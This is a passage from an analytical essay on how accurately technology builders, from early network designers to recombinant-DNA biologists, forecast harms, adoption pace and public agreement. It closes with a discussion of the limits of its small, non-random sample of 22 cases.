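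But "never" is too strong. Baran saw by 1968 that engineers would avoid paying for safeguards, Ware saw that owners would protect only themselves, and Hellman expected the NSA to resist a longer key. *We've Been Here Before*, by Aidinoff and Kaiser, makes a more defensible version of the argument, which is that scientists are poorly equipped to anticipate how public stories about a technology will shape its use. The builders who were right about agreement mostly predicted that someone would resist a cost or a loss of power, which takes less insight than predicting a craze.

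Vermeer explains how governance turned out less by builders' foresight than by whether people shared norms and whether there was something physical to control. He says the internet's risks to national security were largely unforeseen when it began. That fairly describes the protocol designers but not Ware, who was already asking in 1967 whether foreign codebreakers might attack shared computers.

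The gene editing case he describes comes close to a natural experiment. In 2018 a Chinese scientist, who later went to prison, announced the first babies born from edited human embryos. In 2019 Paul Berg, who had led the call for a pause in 1974, joined other scientists in calling for a moratorium on using such embryos to start pregnancies. This time other leading scientists opposed a moratorium, and neither the national academies nor the World Health Organization clearly endorsed one.

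Berg presumably understood scientific politics better in 2019 than in 1974. But the 1974 pause involved a fairly small group of researchers and a narrow question of laboratory safety. By 2019 the field was larger and richer, and the dispute was about ethics as well as safety. The comparison is imperfect because the subjects were different, but it suggests that a builder's success in winning agreement depends heavily on who has to agree.

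Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology is easiest to control when the least is known about its effects, can excuse only some of the poor forecasts, because a lack of information was often not the obstacle. In every case except recombinant DNA, where the main fear was exaggerated, at least one builder described the harm correctly before the main institutions took shape. Baran and Ware did so while the network was still small enough to redesign, but nobody was both able and willing to bear the burden of acting early. Forecasts of the Soviet bomb also failed to improve as evidence accumulated.

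### What a small sample can carry

The 22 rows mostly cover famous people whose papers happened to survive, nearly all of them working in the United States, so they are not a random sample. Eight of the rows are about fission. On AI alone, Hatz found 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear record, and a subject studied this much produces more forecasts to grade.

The rows aren't independent either. Oppenheimer appears in two, and seven of the 16 marks for pace concern the same Soviet test. Leaving those seven out lowers the average for pace from 38% to 33%, so that result does not depend on them. The average for agreement is much more sensitive to single marks, since changing one from wrong to right would raise it from 50% to 61%.

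None of the 16 answers on harm was marked wrong, but this is weaker evidence of good prediction than it appears. Even if the answers were independent and chosen at random, that result would be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 17%. The marking is also lenient, since "partly right" covers both Marconi, who thought he had solved the problem, and the biologists, who greatly exaggerated it.

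A sample like this can refute sweeping claims, because one good counterexample is enough. Asilomar shows that builders don't always underrate harm, and Baran and Ware show that builders sometimes understand how others will behave. But the sample cannot show how often builders are right, or reliably attribute their errors to lack of knowledge, optimism or money. Doing so would require a list of builders chosen without regard to fame, perhaps from old patent registers, and judges who scored each forecast without knowing who made it.
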